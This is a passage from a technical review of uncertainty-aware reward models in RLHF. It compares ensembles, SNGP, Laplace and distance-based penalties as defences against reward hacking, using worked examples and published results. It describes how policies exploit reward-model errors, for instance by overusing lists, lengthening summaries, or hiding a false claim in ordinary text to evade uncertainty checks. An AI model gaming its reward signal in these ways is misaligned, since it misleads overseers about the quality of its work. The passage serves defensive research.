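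Singha's experiments used small grid worlds and simulated robots rather than language models, and estimated uncertainty from an ensemble of value functions and simulated annotators. On a 10-by-10 grid containing traps that gave misleading rewards, Singha's agent visited traps 274 times in its last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 for a standard agent. Its average reward was also lower, at 1.2 compared with 166. Singha describes the low reward as intentional, since traps give high rewards. But reaching the goal earned 10, so an average of 1.2 suggests that the agent seldom got there.

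### Reweighting responses within a group

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, build the uncertainty into GRPO itself. Their reward model predicts several quantiles of the rating that a response might receive. A held-out set of rated responses then determines how wide an interval between quantiles must be to contain the true rating with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. They convert the interval's width into a noise variance for each response and weight its advantage by

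signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance).

The signal variance is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance. If the noise accounts for all the variation, the weights fall almost to zero and the group has little effect on training. Unlike shrinkage before standardisation, this weighting still works when every response is equally uncertain.

Their example also shows a limitation. A user asks for a brief tip, and the policy writes four answers. A good, short one gets a reward of 8, while a long one full of buzzwords gets 20. The group's mean is 9, so ordinary GRPO gives the short answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66. Reweighting can reduce the long answer's advantage to almost zero, but the method still uses the unweighted mean of 9, so it continues to discourage the short answer. Leaving out the long answer would lower the mean to 5.3 and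 make the short answer's advantage positive. A weighted mean would have much the same effect.

The intervals may also fail to widen where reward hacking occurs. Quantiles mainly describe how much ratings vary among similar responses, which is closer to aleatoric than to epistemic uncertainty. The guarantee on the intervals assumes that new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out set, and optimising the policy breaks that assumption. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift may make the method less reliable.

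The main experiments test only predictions on fixed datasets, although the abstract claims less reward hacking. The paper leaves broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work. Across three datasets, the model explained 54 to 99 per cent of the variation in ratings on the half of each test set where it was most confident, compared with 40 to 88 per cent for an ordinary ensemble.

### Filtering, routing and relabelling

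A developer can also use uncertainty to decide which scores to trust. In best-of-n sampling, the simplest rule is to discard every response whose variance exceeds a threshold and keep the highest-scoring one that remains. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.5 removes the hack whether its mean is 4 or 400, so it no longer matters that the variance has a ceiling. If the developer sets the threshold to flag, say, the most uncertain 5 per cent of held-out responses, only the order of the variances matters, not their size.

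An uncertainty threshold treats a response just below it as fully reliable, and it discards good novel responses along with reward hacks. A discarded hack also has no effect on the reinforcement learning update, whereas a heavy penalty would give it a negative advantage and make the policy less likely to produce it again.

When u exceeds the threshold, Xu and colleagues instead ask the judge whether the first response is better, the second is better or they are tied. Unlike dividing by u, asking the judge can reverse a mistaken preference. They select cases by u rather than by how close the preference is, because a close preference may reflect real disagreement that a judge can't settle.

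Routing uncertain pairs to the judge requires few judge calls only while most pairs are familiar. Eight responses to a prompt make 28 pairs. If a tenth of them exceed the uncertainty threshold, about three go to the judge, but if the policy drifts far enough, all 28 do. The policy is then optimising against the judge and can start to exploit the judge's errors.

A human annotator could replace the judge, but would probably be too slow to give a verdict during each training step. Human labels are more useful for retraining the reward model, which corrects the mistaken score. Suppose an annotator gives the hack in the worked example its true value of 1, and ratings have a noise variance of 0.25. Combining this rating with the model's mean of 4 and variance of 1 lowers the mean to 1.6 and the variance to 0.2. With β = 0.1, the penalised score is now 0.60, compared with 0.55 for the honest answer.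 The scores should be close, because the two responses have the same true quality. The same calculation would raise the score of a good response that had been penalised only for being unfamiliar.

Uncertainty about a response's reward is a reason to label that response, even when it is also a reason to lower the reward used for optimisation. Houliston and colleagues describe an earlier method, Active-DPO, that selects the comparisons the policy is most uncertain about. Hahami and colleagues' optimistic formula could serve a similar purpose for a reward model. For a normal distribution, the formula becomes μ + σ²/(2β), which with β = 0.5 gives 5 for the hack and 1.09 for the honest answer. A developer could use this score to send the hack to an annotator first, and use the pessimistic score to discourage the policy from producing it until the label arrives.

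## Would distance from the training data reveal the hacks that ensembles miss?

Distance from the training data would probably reveal some of these hacks, such as summaries much longer than those in the preference data. It would be much less likely to reveal a policy that overuses a familiar format. The case for using a distance-aware estimator against reward hacking has three premises:

1. Hacked responses lie far from the responses in the preference data.
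2. The reward model's hidden representation preserves that distance.
3. The reward model's errors grow with distance.

If all three premises hold, the estimator's uncertainty will be high on hacked responses even when every member of an ensemble overrates them equally. A penalty of the right size can then stop the policy from producing them. But each premise is only partly true.

### Unfamiliar responses and overused ones

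A policy can depart from the preference data by producing kinds of response that the data lack (a change of support) or by producing familiar kinds in new proportions (a change of frequency). A distance-aware estimator evaluates each response separately, so it can detect a new kind of response but not a change in proportions.

In the Helpfulness experiment, the policy seems to have changed mainly how often it writes lists. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each reward model on half of a dataset of 44,000 comparisons. With two responses per comparison, that is about 44,000 responses. If 8 per cent of them were lists, each model's training data included roughly 3,500 lists. A policy that writes lists half the time has changed a great deal, but each of its lists may still have many close neighbours in the training data.

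A very small error can cause this change. Suppose the starting policy also wrote lists 8 per cent of the time, and the reward model overrates every list by the same amount. The formula for the optimal policy then multiplies the odds of a list by exp(error/β). Moving from 8 to 50 per cent means multiplying the odds by 11.5, so an error of 0.12 is enough when β = 0.05, the KL weight in the run that Eisenstein and colleagues examined. For comparison, reward models of the same size scored the best of 32 responses about 1.6 points above an average one.

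Some of the lists may still be far from the training data, because distance also depends on the prompt. If most lists in the training data were replies to requests for several items, a bulleted reply to a yes-or-no question could be far from all of them.

Summaries of twice the usual length are more likely to lie outside the support of the training data, but this depends on how much the training lengths vary. If training summaries average 120 characters with a standard deviation of 30, a 240-character summary is four standard deviations above the mean and almost unprecedented. If the standard deviation is 80, about one training summary in fifteen is at least that long.

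The table sorts the five known hacks on this basis, but the sorting is a conjecture because it relies on average statistics rather than measured distances.

| Hack | Likely change | Would a typical example look distant? |
|---|---|---|
| More lists (Helpfulness) | Frequency | Probably not |
| Longer summaries (TL;DR) | Support | Probably |
| More copying (TL;DR) | Mostly frequency | Probably not |
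| Shorter news summaries (XSum/NLI) | Possibly towards the training data | Probably not |
| Fewer numbers (XSum/NLI) | Frequency | Probably not |

Copying counts as mostly a change in frequency because the longest copied run averaged only 49 characters, about eight words, and many ordinary summaries probably repeat that much of a post. The news summaries differ because their reward models were trained on ANLI, a dataset of passages paired with statements to check against them, and not on summaries. Most of those statements are short, so shortening a summary could bring it closer to the training data.

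Some evidence supports the premise that hacks are far from the training data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that hacked responses are outliers in its reward model's hidden space, though it measures distance from the starting policy's outputs, not from the preference data. But other hacks may be close to the training data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If its training responses often contained apologies, an apology would not make a new response distant from them.

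### Does the representation preserve the distance?

A distance-based estimator can miss even a very unusual response if the network's features don't preserve what makes it unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that training doesn't encourage a network to learn features that don't help with its task. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by their distance from the training images in feature space. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily.

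Researchers call this feature collapse: the network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same hidden vector. It could also hide a reward hack. If the final vector lost information about copying during fine-tuning, a summary made entirely of copied sentences would look like any other.

Starting from a large pretrained model helps because it has learned many more features. However, Li and colleagues found that even their largest vision model did not fully separate a difficult set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones. A classifier trained on labelled examples of both still had an AUROC below 0.95.

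Distance can also miss a hack that shifts a feature the network does represent. Suppose a hidden vector has 4,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 across the training data. An ordinary response's squared distance from the mean averages 4,000, with a standard deviation of about 89. A hack that moves one feature by five standard deviations raises that average by only 25. The hack would be obvious from that feature alone, but total distance would detect it with an AUROC of only about 0.58.

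Li and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet. Computing distance along only the most useful directions raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one set of images worked badly for others.

They also found that more training data can make detection worse. They fitted a Laplace approximation, the method that SNGP uses, to the last layer of an image classifier. As the training set grew, the uncertainty shrank until the layer was little better at detecting unfamiliar images than one with no uncertainty estimate. The earlier calculation with 1,024 random features suggests that SNGP could have the same problem, although an exact Gaussian process would not.

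### Does error grow with distance?

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that distance from the training data would reveal hacks that ensembles miss. They added a second output to the reward model and trained it to predict each next token in the preference data. They call a response unsupported if this output gives any token in it zero probability. In practice this must mean a very low probability, because the probability never reaches exactly zero.

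The team collected responses throughout reinforcement learning and paired each with the starting policy's response to the same prompt. The proxy reward model agreed with an 8-billion-parameter gold model on 75.91 per cent of the supported pairs but 58.10 per cent of the unsupported ones. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

Distance may not explain the whole gap. Unsupported responses were most common late in training, when the policy had already learned to favour responses that the proxy scores too highly. The test also used token probabilities, which may not match distances between hidden vectors.

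In other fields, unfamiliar inputs are not always the ones a model gets wrong. In tests on medical images, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that feature-based methods detected unfamiliar inputs better than confidence-based methods did, but were worse at detecting wrong predictions.

Biases that annotators share can make a reward model wrong even about responses close to its training data. Suppose annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 70 per cent of the time. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss would then learn to score the wrong answer 0.85 higher. Ten times as many comparisons would lower the uncertainty of both an ensemble and an SNGP without correcting the error. Correcting it would take different evidence, such as labels from experts who check the facts. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the reward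 model has learned preferences correctly.

A distance penalty could still limit how far a policy exaggerates such a bias. If annotators slightly prefer long summaries for bad reasons, the policy will learn to write long ones, but the penalty could stop it from writing summaries longer than any the annotators saw.

### Good answers that look unfamiliar

A distance penalty also lowers the score of good answers that are new. Liu and colleagues note that their worst-case argument for an even split is too cautious when an unfamiliar input is closely related to a familiar one, as a pickup truck is to other trucks. Many improvements that developers want from reinforcement learning are like this, such as a clearer version of a familiar explanation.

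*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking that result from sparse data. In Type I, the policy learns to produce a poor response that looks good by chance. In Type II, it unlearns a good response that looks bad by chance. Penalising every sparsely covered response reduces Type I hacking but can make Type II worse. The standard guarantee for pessimistic methods is only that they match the best policy the data cover, which may be worse than the starting policy.

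Dai and colleagues propose an especially strict method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO). It assigns the lowest possible value to every unsupported token, although their figures show that the reward model was right more often than wrong on unsupported responses. In their tests, BSPO prevented over-optimisation and beat all five alternatives, including two ensemble methods.

An independent test was less favourable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared BSPO with a GRPO variant that had no special protection against hacking. The table gives the percentage of TL;DR summaries that a gold judge preferred to human-written ones.

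| Policy | GRPO variant | BSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 21.0 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 66.9 | 78.3 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 89.9 | 63.1 |

BSPO helped the two smaller policies and harmed the two larger ones. Over-caution would produce this pattern, because the larger policies had larger reward models, and better reward models make fewer errors for the restriction to prevent. But the evidence is weak, because each BSPO result for the larger policies comes from a single run.

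Over-caution is worse when a penalty does not depend on which scores are reliable. Ono and colleagues analyse such a penalty for a reward model with a linear output layer. The penalty is based on the worst case for the policy's average reward, and they prove that it pushes the policy in one shared direction, regardless of which individual scores are reliable. A distance-aware estimator avoids this by giving each response its own uncertainty.

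### A policy that searches for low uncertainty

Optimisation favours the errors that an uncertainty estimate misses, and a larger penalty may not remove them all. Suppose there are 1,000 hacks that each raise the reward by 3 points without improving the answer, and their penalties follow a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The average hack loses a point, but about 160 still gain. Raising the mean penalty to 6 still leaves one or two that gain, which is enough for a policy to exploit.

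Hiding a hack in ordinary text can lower the estimated uncertainty. For example, a false claim in an otherwise typical answer may barely move the final hidden vector, even if it makes the answer more persuasive.

An ensemble has the same weakness, since optimising a policy against it can exploit errors that all its members share. Those errors may lie far from the data, where nothing limits their size. If a distance penalty works as intended, it keeps the policy close to responses that annotators have judged, where large errors should be rarer. The remaining errors would mostly come from annotators' biases and from small but important differences between responses, such as the false claim. Feature collapse removes this advantage because a response unlike any in the training data can then have a hidden vector close to those of the training responses.

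### What does distance add to the KL penalty?

The KL penalty measures departure from the starting policy, so measuring distance from the preference data adds most when those data differ from what the starting policy generates. Eisenstein and colleagues note that they generally do differ, because the annotated responses usually come from other models. In the Helpfulness data, a model with 52 billion parameters generated the responses, while the policy started from the smallest version of PaLM-2 in their study.

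Suppose half of the starting policy's answers contain a table, but no response in the preference data does. Suppose also that one in 10,000 of the policy's answers includes a worked example, compared with 30 per cent of responses in the preference data. The next table compares two changes to this policy, assuming nothing else about its answers changes.

| Change | KL divergence | Distance from preference data |
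|---|---|---|
| Answers with tables rise from 50% to 90% | 0.37 | High |
| Answers with worked examples rise from 0.01% to 50% | 3.91 | Low |

The KL penalty is more than ten times as large for the worked examples as for the tables, even though the reward model can score the worked examples more reliably. A distance penalty would discourage the tables and barely affect the worked examples.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that reward hacking can occur even when the policy stays close to its starting point. In one of their examples, the starting policy chooses each of three responses equally often. The data cover the best response well but include the worst only once. If the best is 1 point better than the worst, an annotator comparing them will prefer the worst about 27 per cent of the time. When this happens, DPO and several related methods can give the worst response too much weight. Keeping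 the policy close to its starting point does not prevent this, because the starting policy already chooses that response a third of the time.

Dai and colleagues found a similar mismatch in training. Policies trained with a KL penalty began to over-optimise at smaller KL divergences than BSPO, which kept improving at greater distances from the starting policy. They conclude that the region near the starting policy does not match the region where the reward model is accurate.

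Many synthetic experiments are poorly suited to testing whether distance from the training data reveals hacks that ensembles miss. Coste and colleagues and Ono and colleagues both had the starting policy write the responses that the gold model compared, so the policy began close to the preference data. Such experiments may understate the benefit of measuring distance.

The KL penalty is still useful because it grows as lists take up a larger share of the policy's output, whereas a distance penalty on each list stays the same. Ono and colleagues found that their method, which gives less weight to responses with unreliable scores, did not replace the KL penalty either. With a KL weight of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without their method, but with weights of 0.005 and 0.01, the method improved the results.

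### Testing many responses together

Comparing many responses can reveal changes in frequency that can't be seen in any single response. If a policy writes lists 8 per cent of the time, a batch of 200 responses should contain about 16 lists, give or take 4. If the policy doubles its rate, the batch will contain about 32, which would be very unlikely by chance at the old rate. This test would therefore detect the change long before half the responses were lists.

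A developer who doesn't know in advance which feature to count can train a classifier to tell the policy's responses from those in the preference data, a technique that *Rank2Reward* (2024) uses in robotics. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a response a probability c of coming from the policy, then c/(1 − c) estimates the density ratio, which is how many times as common such responses are in the policy's output as in the preference data. If lists make up 50 per cent of the policy's responses and 8 per cent of those in the preference data, c is 0.86 for a list and the ratio is 6.25. For all other responses, the ratio is 0.54.

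This avoids one of the main obstacles that Li and colleagues describe. Ordinary detectors must select the relevant features without examples of the unfamiliar inputs, but the classifier can train on as many of the policy's responses as it needs.

A ratio shows that the policy has changed, but not whether it has become worse. One option is to subtract α times the logarithm of the ratio from the reward, which amounts to a KL penalty measured from the preference data instead of the starting policy. In the earlier list example, adding this penalty with α = 0.05 would reduce the share of lists from 50 to 23 per cent, whether or not lists really were 0.12 points better.

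Another option is to improve the reward model on the responses that the policy now favours. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy moves, using density ratios to weight the existing comparisons, which improved results in summarisation and chatbot tasks. In the list example, each training list would count 6.25 times. The method needs the starting policy's probability for every training response, though a classifier might provide a substitute. Uneven weights also waste data. With these ratios, 44,000 responses would be worth only about 13,000 equally weighted ones.

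Other measures compare distributions of scores rather than text. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare proxy rewards with gold rewards. This can reveal differences among the highest-scoring responses that comparing averages would miss, but it requires a gold reward model.

Conformal prediction under covariate shift also uses density ratios, to set an error margin. Suppose a developer has trusted ratings for a held-out set in which 8 per cent of the responses are lists. The reward model's errors are 2 on lists and at most 0.5 on other responses. Ordinary conformal prediction with a 90 per cent coverage target sets a margin of 0.5, which is too small for a policy that writes lists half the time. Weighting each error by its density ratio makes lists count for half of the total weight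 and raises the margin to 2.

In its simplest form, the method gives almost the same margin to every response, so subtracting the margin would barely change their ranking. A developer could use the rise from 0.5 to 2 as a warning, or calculate separate margins for lists and other responses. Either way, the held-out set must contain some examples of each kind of response that the policy produces. If the policy produces a new kind, the held-out set has no errors for it to reweight, and only a distance-aware estimate or new labels could help.

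## What have experiments with distance-aware reward models found?

Experiments have found that distance-based uncertainty can identify many of a reward model's mistakes with little loss of accuracy. Penalising related kinds of uncertainty has also reduced over-optimisation. But nobody appears to have tested whether SNGP protects a policy better than an ensemble does. Only one published reward model seems to use SNGP, and its developers used the uncertainty to decide when to consult a stronger judge, not to penalise rewards. The nearest comparisons are between ensembles and simpler estimators that, like SNGP, need only one reward model.

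### An SNGP preference model

Xu and colleagues built their SNGP preference model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 4,096 random features in the Gaussian process layer. They trained it on 6,766 pairs of responses from HelpSteer2-Preference, which rates the strength of each preference from 1 to 3, and multiplied each pair's loss by that rating. They made two training passes through the data, then a separate pass for the covariance.

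They also trained an ordinary preference model that was identical except for its plain linear output layer. The table gives both models' accuracy on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs and on two benchmarks that neither was trained on. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, and RM-Bench has 11,943.

| Test | Ordinary model (%) | SNGP model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 validation | 80.1 | 79.3 |
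| RewardBench | 87.7 | 87.3 |
| RM-Bench | 68.7 | 68.0 |

The validation set has only 352 pairs, so the gap there is about three pairs. These figures come from the learning rate that did best on the validation set. At the two other rates tried for both models, SNGP trailed on RewardBench by 0.7 and 1.6 points. Adding SNGP therefore seems to reduce accuracy slightly, though far less than one might have expected from the independent benchmark of image classifiers.

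The experiment gives more evidence about the Gaussian process layer than about spectral normalisation, because Xu and colleagues normalised only the linear layer in the final transformer block and did not train a version without normalisation. Any distance awareness must come mainly from the features that the model had already learned.

As intended, the uncertainty estimates were higher on both benchmarks than on HelpSteer2, and accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. The correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with thousands of pairs the same would be true of even a weak correlation. The number of mistakes that can be caught using the uncertainty estimates is a better measure of the size of the effect.

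### How many mistakes does the uncertainty catch?

Xu and colleagues sent the most uncertain pairs to their judge, DeepSeek-R1, and kept the preference model's prediction for the rest. As a control, they sent the same number of pairs chosen at random. Both methods use the judge equally often, so the difference in their results shows how much the uncertainty estimate helps.

| Benchmark | Share sent to judge (%) | Chosen by uncertainty: accuracy (%) | Chosen at random: accuracy (%) |
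|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2 | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 24.1 | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| RewardBench | 42.5 | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 26.7 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |

Sending every pair to the judge gave 92.3 per cent on RewardBench and 88.1 per cent on RM-Bench. On RewardBench, this was a gain of 5.0 points. Sending only the most uncertain 42.5 per cent of pairs gained 4.3 points, compared with 1.8 for the random choice. The judge also took longer on the uncertain pairs, which suggests that they were harder. Even so, routing by uncertainty reached 89.2 per cent in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1 per cent.

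The one exception was RewardBench's safety questions, where random routing did better at the largest share, with 91.6 per cent compared with 90.0. The judge alone was only 1.7 points better than the preference model on these questions, so there was little to gain from routing and the difference may be noise. The result would also fit a preference model that makes most of its safety mistakes on pairs that resemble its training data.

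The results on RM-Bench's hard subset, where the response with better content has the less appealing style, matter more for reward hacking. With 44.1 per cent of all pairs sent to the judge, routing by uncertainty captured 94 per cent of the judge's advantage on easy pairs and 60 per cent on hard ones. Random routing captured 56 per cent on easy pairs and 42 per cent on hard ones. Uncertainty routing did better on easy pairs partly because the preference model got only 13 per cent of them wrong, compared with 55 per cent of the hard ones, and it is easier to catch nearly all of a small number of mistakes. Still, a policy that learns to write in a persuasive style would exploit mistakes like those on the hard pairs, and the uncertainty estimate missed many of them.

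### How uncertain did the model become?

Xu and colleagues do not calculate how unfamiliar the RewardBench pairs were to the Gaussian process layer, but their formulas and published settings allow a rough estimate. Their uncertainty u equals 1 for a pair with no variance. Before the layer has processed any data, every pair has a variance of about 1,000 and a u of about 100. But about 98 per cent of RewardBench pairs had a u below 1.45, which corresponds to a variance of 0.11, and none had a u above 10.

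The layer thus treated nearly all of these supposedly out-of-distribution pairs as well covered by 6,766 comparisons. A variance of 0.11 is possible only if the training pairs and the benchmark pairs lie mostly along the same few hundred directions in feature space. If the 13,532 training examples (each pair in both orders) had been spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, the variance would have been at least 1.2 everywhere, and u at least 3.6.

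One explanation is that the benchmark pairs resemble the training pairs in the respects that matter for judging them. Another is feature collapse, in which the network maps different kinds of pair to similar vectors. Accuracy on RM-Bench was only 68 per cent, so even if the pairs did resemble the training data, the resemblance did not make the model reliable. Measuring u on obviously strange inputs, such as repetitive or scrambled text, would help distinguish these explanations.

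Routing depends only on the order of the pairs, so a narrow range of uncertainty does not hinder it. The range matters more for adjusting rewards. Dividing by a u of 1.45 lowers a predicted preference of 88 per cent to 80 per cent. Subtracting the variance divided by 2β, with β = 0.1, would lower a score of 2 by about half a point. Neither adjustment would do much against a hack that the model overrates by 3 points.

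### Results after reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues then used the preference model to train a policy, again starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy wrote four responses to each of 19,456 prompts, with a KL penalty weight of 0.01. The table compares the resulting policies on three tests that use a strong language model as the judge. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 scores are win rates against fixed models, and the AlpacaEval figures below are corrected for length. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

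| Policy | Pairs sent to judge (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 24.5 | 22.3 | 7.47 |
| Trained without the judge | 0 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 7.65 |
| Trained with random routing | 17.5 | 28.5 | 26.0 | 7.45 |
| Trained with uncertainty routing | 18.3 | 29.8 | 26.5 | 7.71 |

Uncertainty routing came first on every test, but the margins are small. On Arena-Hard, the confidence intervals overlap, at 27.6 to 31.7 per cent for uncertainty routing and 26.5 to 30.3 per cent for random routing. Uncertainty routing also scored higher on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval in two further experiments with fewer judge calls, which makes a real benefit more likely. However, random routing of 6.4 per cent of pairs scored only 26.5 on Arena-Hard, below the policy trained without the judge. Occasional calls to a more accurate judge should not make a policy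 worse, so differences of a point or two between individual training runs may well be noise.

These results do not show whether SNGP prevents reward hacking. The experiments had no gold reward to plot against KL divergence, so a rise and fall in quality could have gone unnoticed. Training also covered only about 76 batches of prompts, which may be too few for over-optimisation to begin. Without the judge, the policy improved on all three tests. Its AlpacaEval answers became 7 per cent shorter on average, so it had not learned to win by writing longer ones.

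The experiment also did not include an ensemble, so another uncertainty estimate might have chosen the pairs just as well. For pairs the judge did not see, the method divided the preference score by u instead of subtracting a penalty.

### Uncertainty about the adapter weights

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) tested a penalty more directly in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They fine-tuned a reward model with LoRA, then applied the Laplace approximation to the adapter weights throughout the network, whereas SNGP applies it only to its output layer.

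A linear approximation gives the variance of a reward as jᵀΣj, where j is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights and Σ is the covariance of those weights after training. The variance is large when the reward depends on combinations of weights that the training comparisons hardly constrained. It includes some of the uncertainty about the network's features, which SNGP leaves out. Yang and colleagues intend the variance to increase with distance from the training data, but the method does not guarantee this.

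Their experiment followed the synthetic design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 1.4 billion and a proxy of 70 million. They drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and evaluated best-of-n sampling. With the ordinary reward model, the gold reward fell when n became large. Subtracting a multiple of either the variance or the standard deviation improved results considerably, and the variance worked slightly better at low KL divergence. The paper shows these gains only as curves, without numerical values.

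Yang and colleagues also compared an ordinary ensemble with an ensemble of Laplace models. The ordinary ensemble clearly beat the ordinary single model, and the Laplace ensemble did better still. This agrees with the results for ensembles of SNGPs on images, where the two kinds of uncertainty complemented each other. But the plots do not compare a single Laplace model with an ordinary ensemble, so it is unclear whether one can replace the other. The ordinary ensemble also appears to have averaged its members' scores without penalising disagreement, and a penalty might have narrowed the gap between the two ensembles.

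The formula for the Laplace ensemble treats the members' errors as independent, so it understates the variance of their average if the errors are positively correlated. Tuning the size of the penalty can correct for this if the correlation is the same on every response, but not if it is higher on hacked responses than on ordinary ones. The penalty also ignores disagreement between members, which is the signal an ordinary ensemble provides.

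The paper gives an example of severe over-optimisation in which a policy was asked to name a company that gives back to its community. After long training against the proxy, the policy's answer degenerated into repeating words such as "quality" and "integrity". The proxy scored it 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9. Text like this is far from any sensible training response, so a distance-aware estimator should have a good chance of detecting it. The conclusion reports that the Laplace method also gave the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but the results section covers only best-of-n sampling.

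### Uncertainty from the final vector

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, tested a simpler estimate in reinforcement learning and compared it with ensembles. It needs only the reward model's final vector for each response, which they call e:

u = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = λI + the sum over training responses of eeᵀ.

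The constant b scales the uncertainty, and λ keeps the matrix M invertible. A response has low uncertainty if its vector points in a direction that many training vectors share. Zhang and colleagues derive the formula as a bound on the error in the reward, assuming an infinitely wide network. A developer can compute M⁻¹ once for an existing reward model, after which each response needs little extra computation.

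This estimate responds to unfamiliar directions but is not fully distance-aware. Suppose 100 training responses all have the value 1 for one feature and 0 for another, with λ = 1. A new response with values (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b. One with values (10, 0) also has an uncertainty of about b, ten times that of a training response. Because the reward is linear in the same vector, exaggerating the familiar feature raises the reward and the uncertainty in the same proportion. Subtracting a multiple of u therefore either prevents the exaggeration from the start or never stops it, as with the ensemble whose members all rewarded longer summaries. Layer normalisation limits how far a single feature can grow, which reduces the problem but does not solve it.

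The matrix M also overstates how much information the comparisons contain. If the feature is politeness and every training response is equally polite, the comparisons cannot show how much politeness is worth, but M still counts all 100 responses as evidence about it. The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* uses the difference between the two vectors in each comparison. That difference is zero for politeness, so the comparisons do not reduce the head's uncertainty about it.

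Zhang and colleagues tested the estimate by training a policy and a proxy reward model, each with 7 billion parameters, with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. They scored the policy's responses every ten steps during PPO training. The uncertainty grew with the gap between proxy and gold reward on both TL;DR and Anthropic HH, a set of assistant conversations. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well. On TL;DR, its uncertainty did not rise steadily with the gap, and increasing the ensemble to five models did not help.

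The evidence is weaker than it may look. Both the gap and the uncertainty tend to grow during training, so they would correlate even if, of two responses from the same step, the overrated one had no higher uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues also included an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models, but claim an advantage only over the ensemble of smaller models.

### A penalty on the whole policy

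Zhang and colleagues used the uncertainty in two ways. One method subtracts a penalty from each response's reward, as Coste and colleagues did with ensembles. The other, adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), changes the weights of the reward model's output layer, within a confidence region, to those that most reduce the policy's average reward relative to a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people.

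This problem has an exact solution. If g is the average vector of the policy's responses minus the average vector of the reference responses, the total penalty works out as

b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

The penalty therefore depends on how far the policy's average has moved. This may help AdvPO catch changes in frequency, which distance measured on single responses tends to miss. If lists rise from 8 to 50 per cent of the policy's output but remain at 8 per cent of the references, the average vector moves even if every list looks familiar. Zhang and colleagues do not discuss this case. The corresponding weakness, which Ono and colleagues identified in penalties on the average, is that they ignore how reliable each response's own score is.

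In the synthetic tests, ordinary PPO over-optimised on both datasets, while AdvPO kept the gold reward high and the KL divergence small. In the next experiments, the reward models were trained on human preferences. GPT-4 and human judges together compared the finished policies in pairs, because GPT-4 alone was too sensitive to the order of the answers. Each figure in the table is the percentage of comparisons the method on the left won minus the percentage it lost.

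| Comparison | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Per-response penalty against PPO | +6.5 | +20 |
| Per-response penalty against 3B ensemble | +8.5 | +38 |
| AdvPO against PPO | +11 | +57 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | +10 | +16 |
| AdvPO against 3B ensemble | +12.5 | +57 |
| AdvPO against LoRA ensemble | +46.5 | +68 |

The comparison between the per-response penalty and the 3B ensemble is the closest in the literature to the test this question needs. Both methods subtract an uncertainty penalty from each reward during reinforcement learning, but the per-response penalty estimates uncertainty from a single network. On TL;DR, the single network won easily. The rounding of the percentages suggests about 200 comparisons on Anthropic HH and 100 on TL;DR. If so, the margins of error are about 12 and 17 points, and chance could explain the lead on Anthropic HH but not the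 one on TL;DR.

The penalty beat plain PPO by 20 points on TL;DR when both used the 7-billion-parameter network, which is good evidence that the penalty helps. The 38-point lead over the ensemble combines the effect of the penalty with the effect of a larger model, because the ensemble's members had 3 billion parameters each. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models over-optimise less, so the single network might have beaten the ensemble even without an uncertainty estimate. The comparison is useful for deciding how to use a fixed amount of memory, but it doesn't show which method estimates uncertainty better.

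Reference responses also explain much of AdvPO's success on TL;DR. Its lead over PPO was 57 points when PPO had no references and 16 when it did. On Anthropic HH, where the references were of mixed quality, giving them to PPO made almost no difference. The LoRA ensemble's heavy defeats are harder to interpret because it also did much worse against AdvPO than the 3B ensemble did.

### A wider comparison on fixed data

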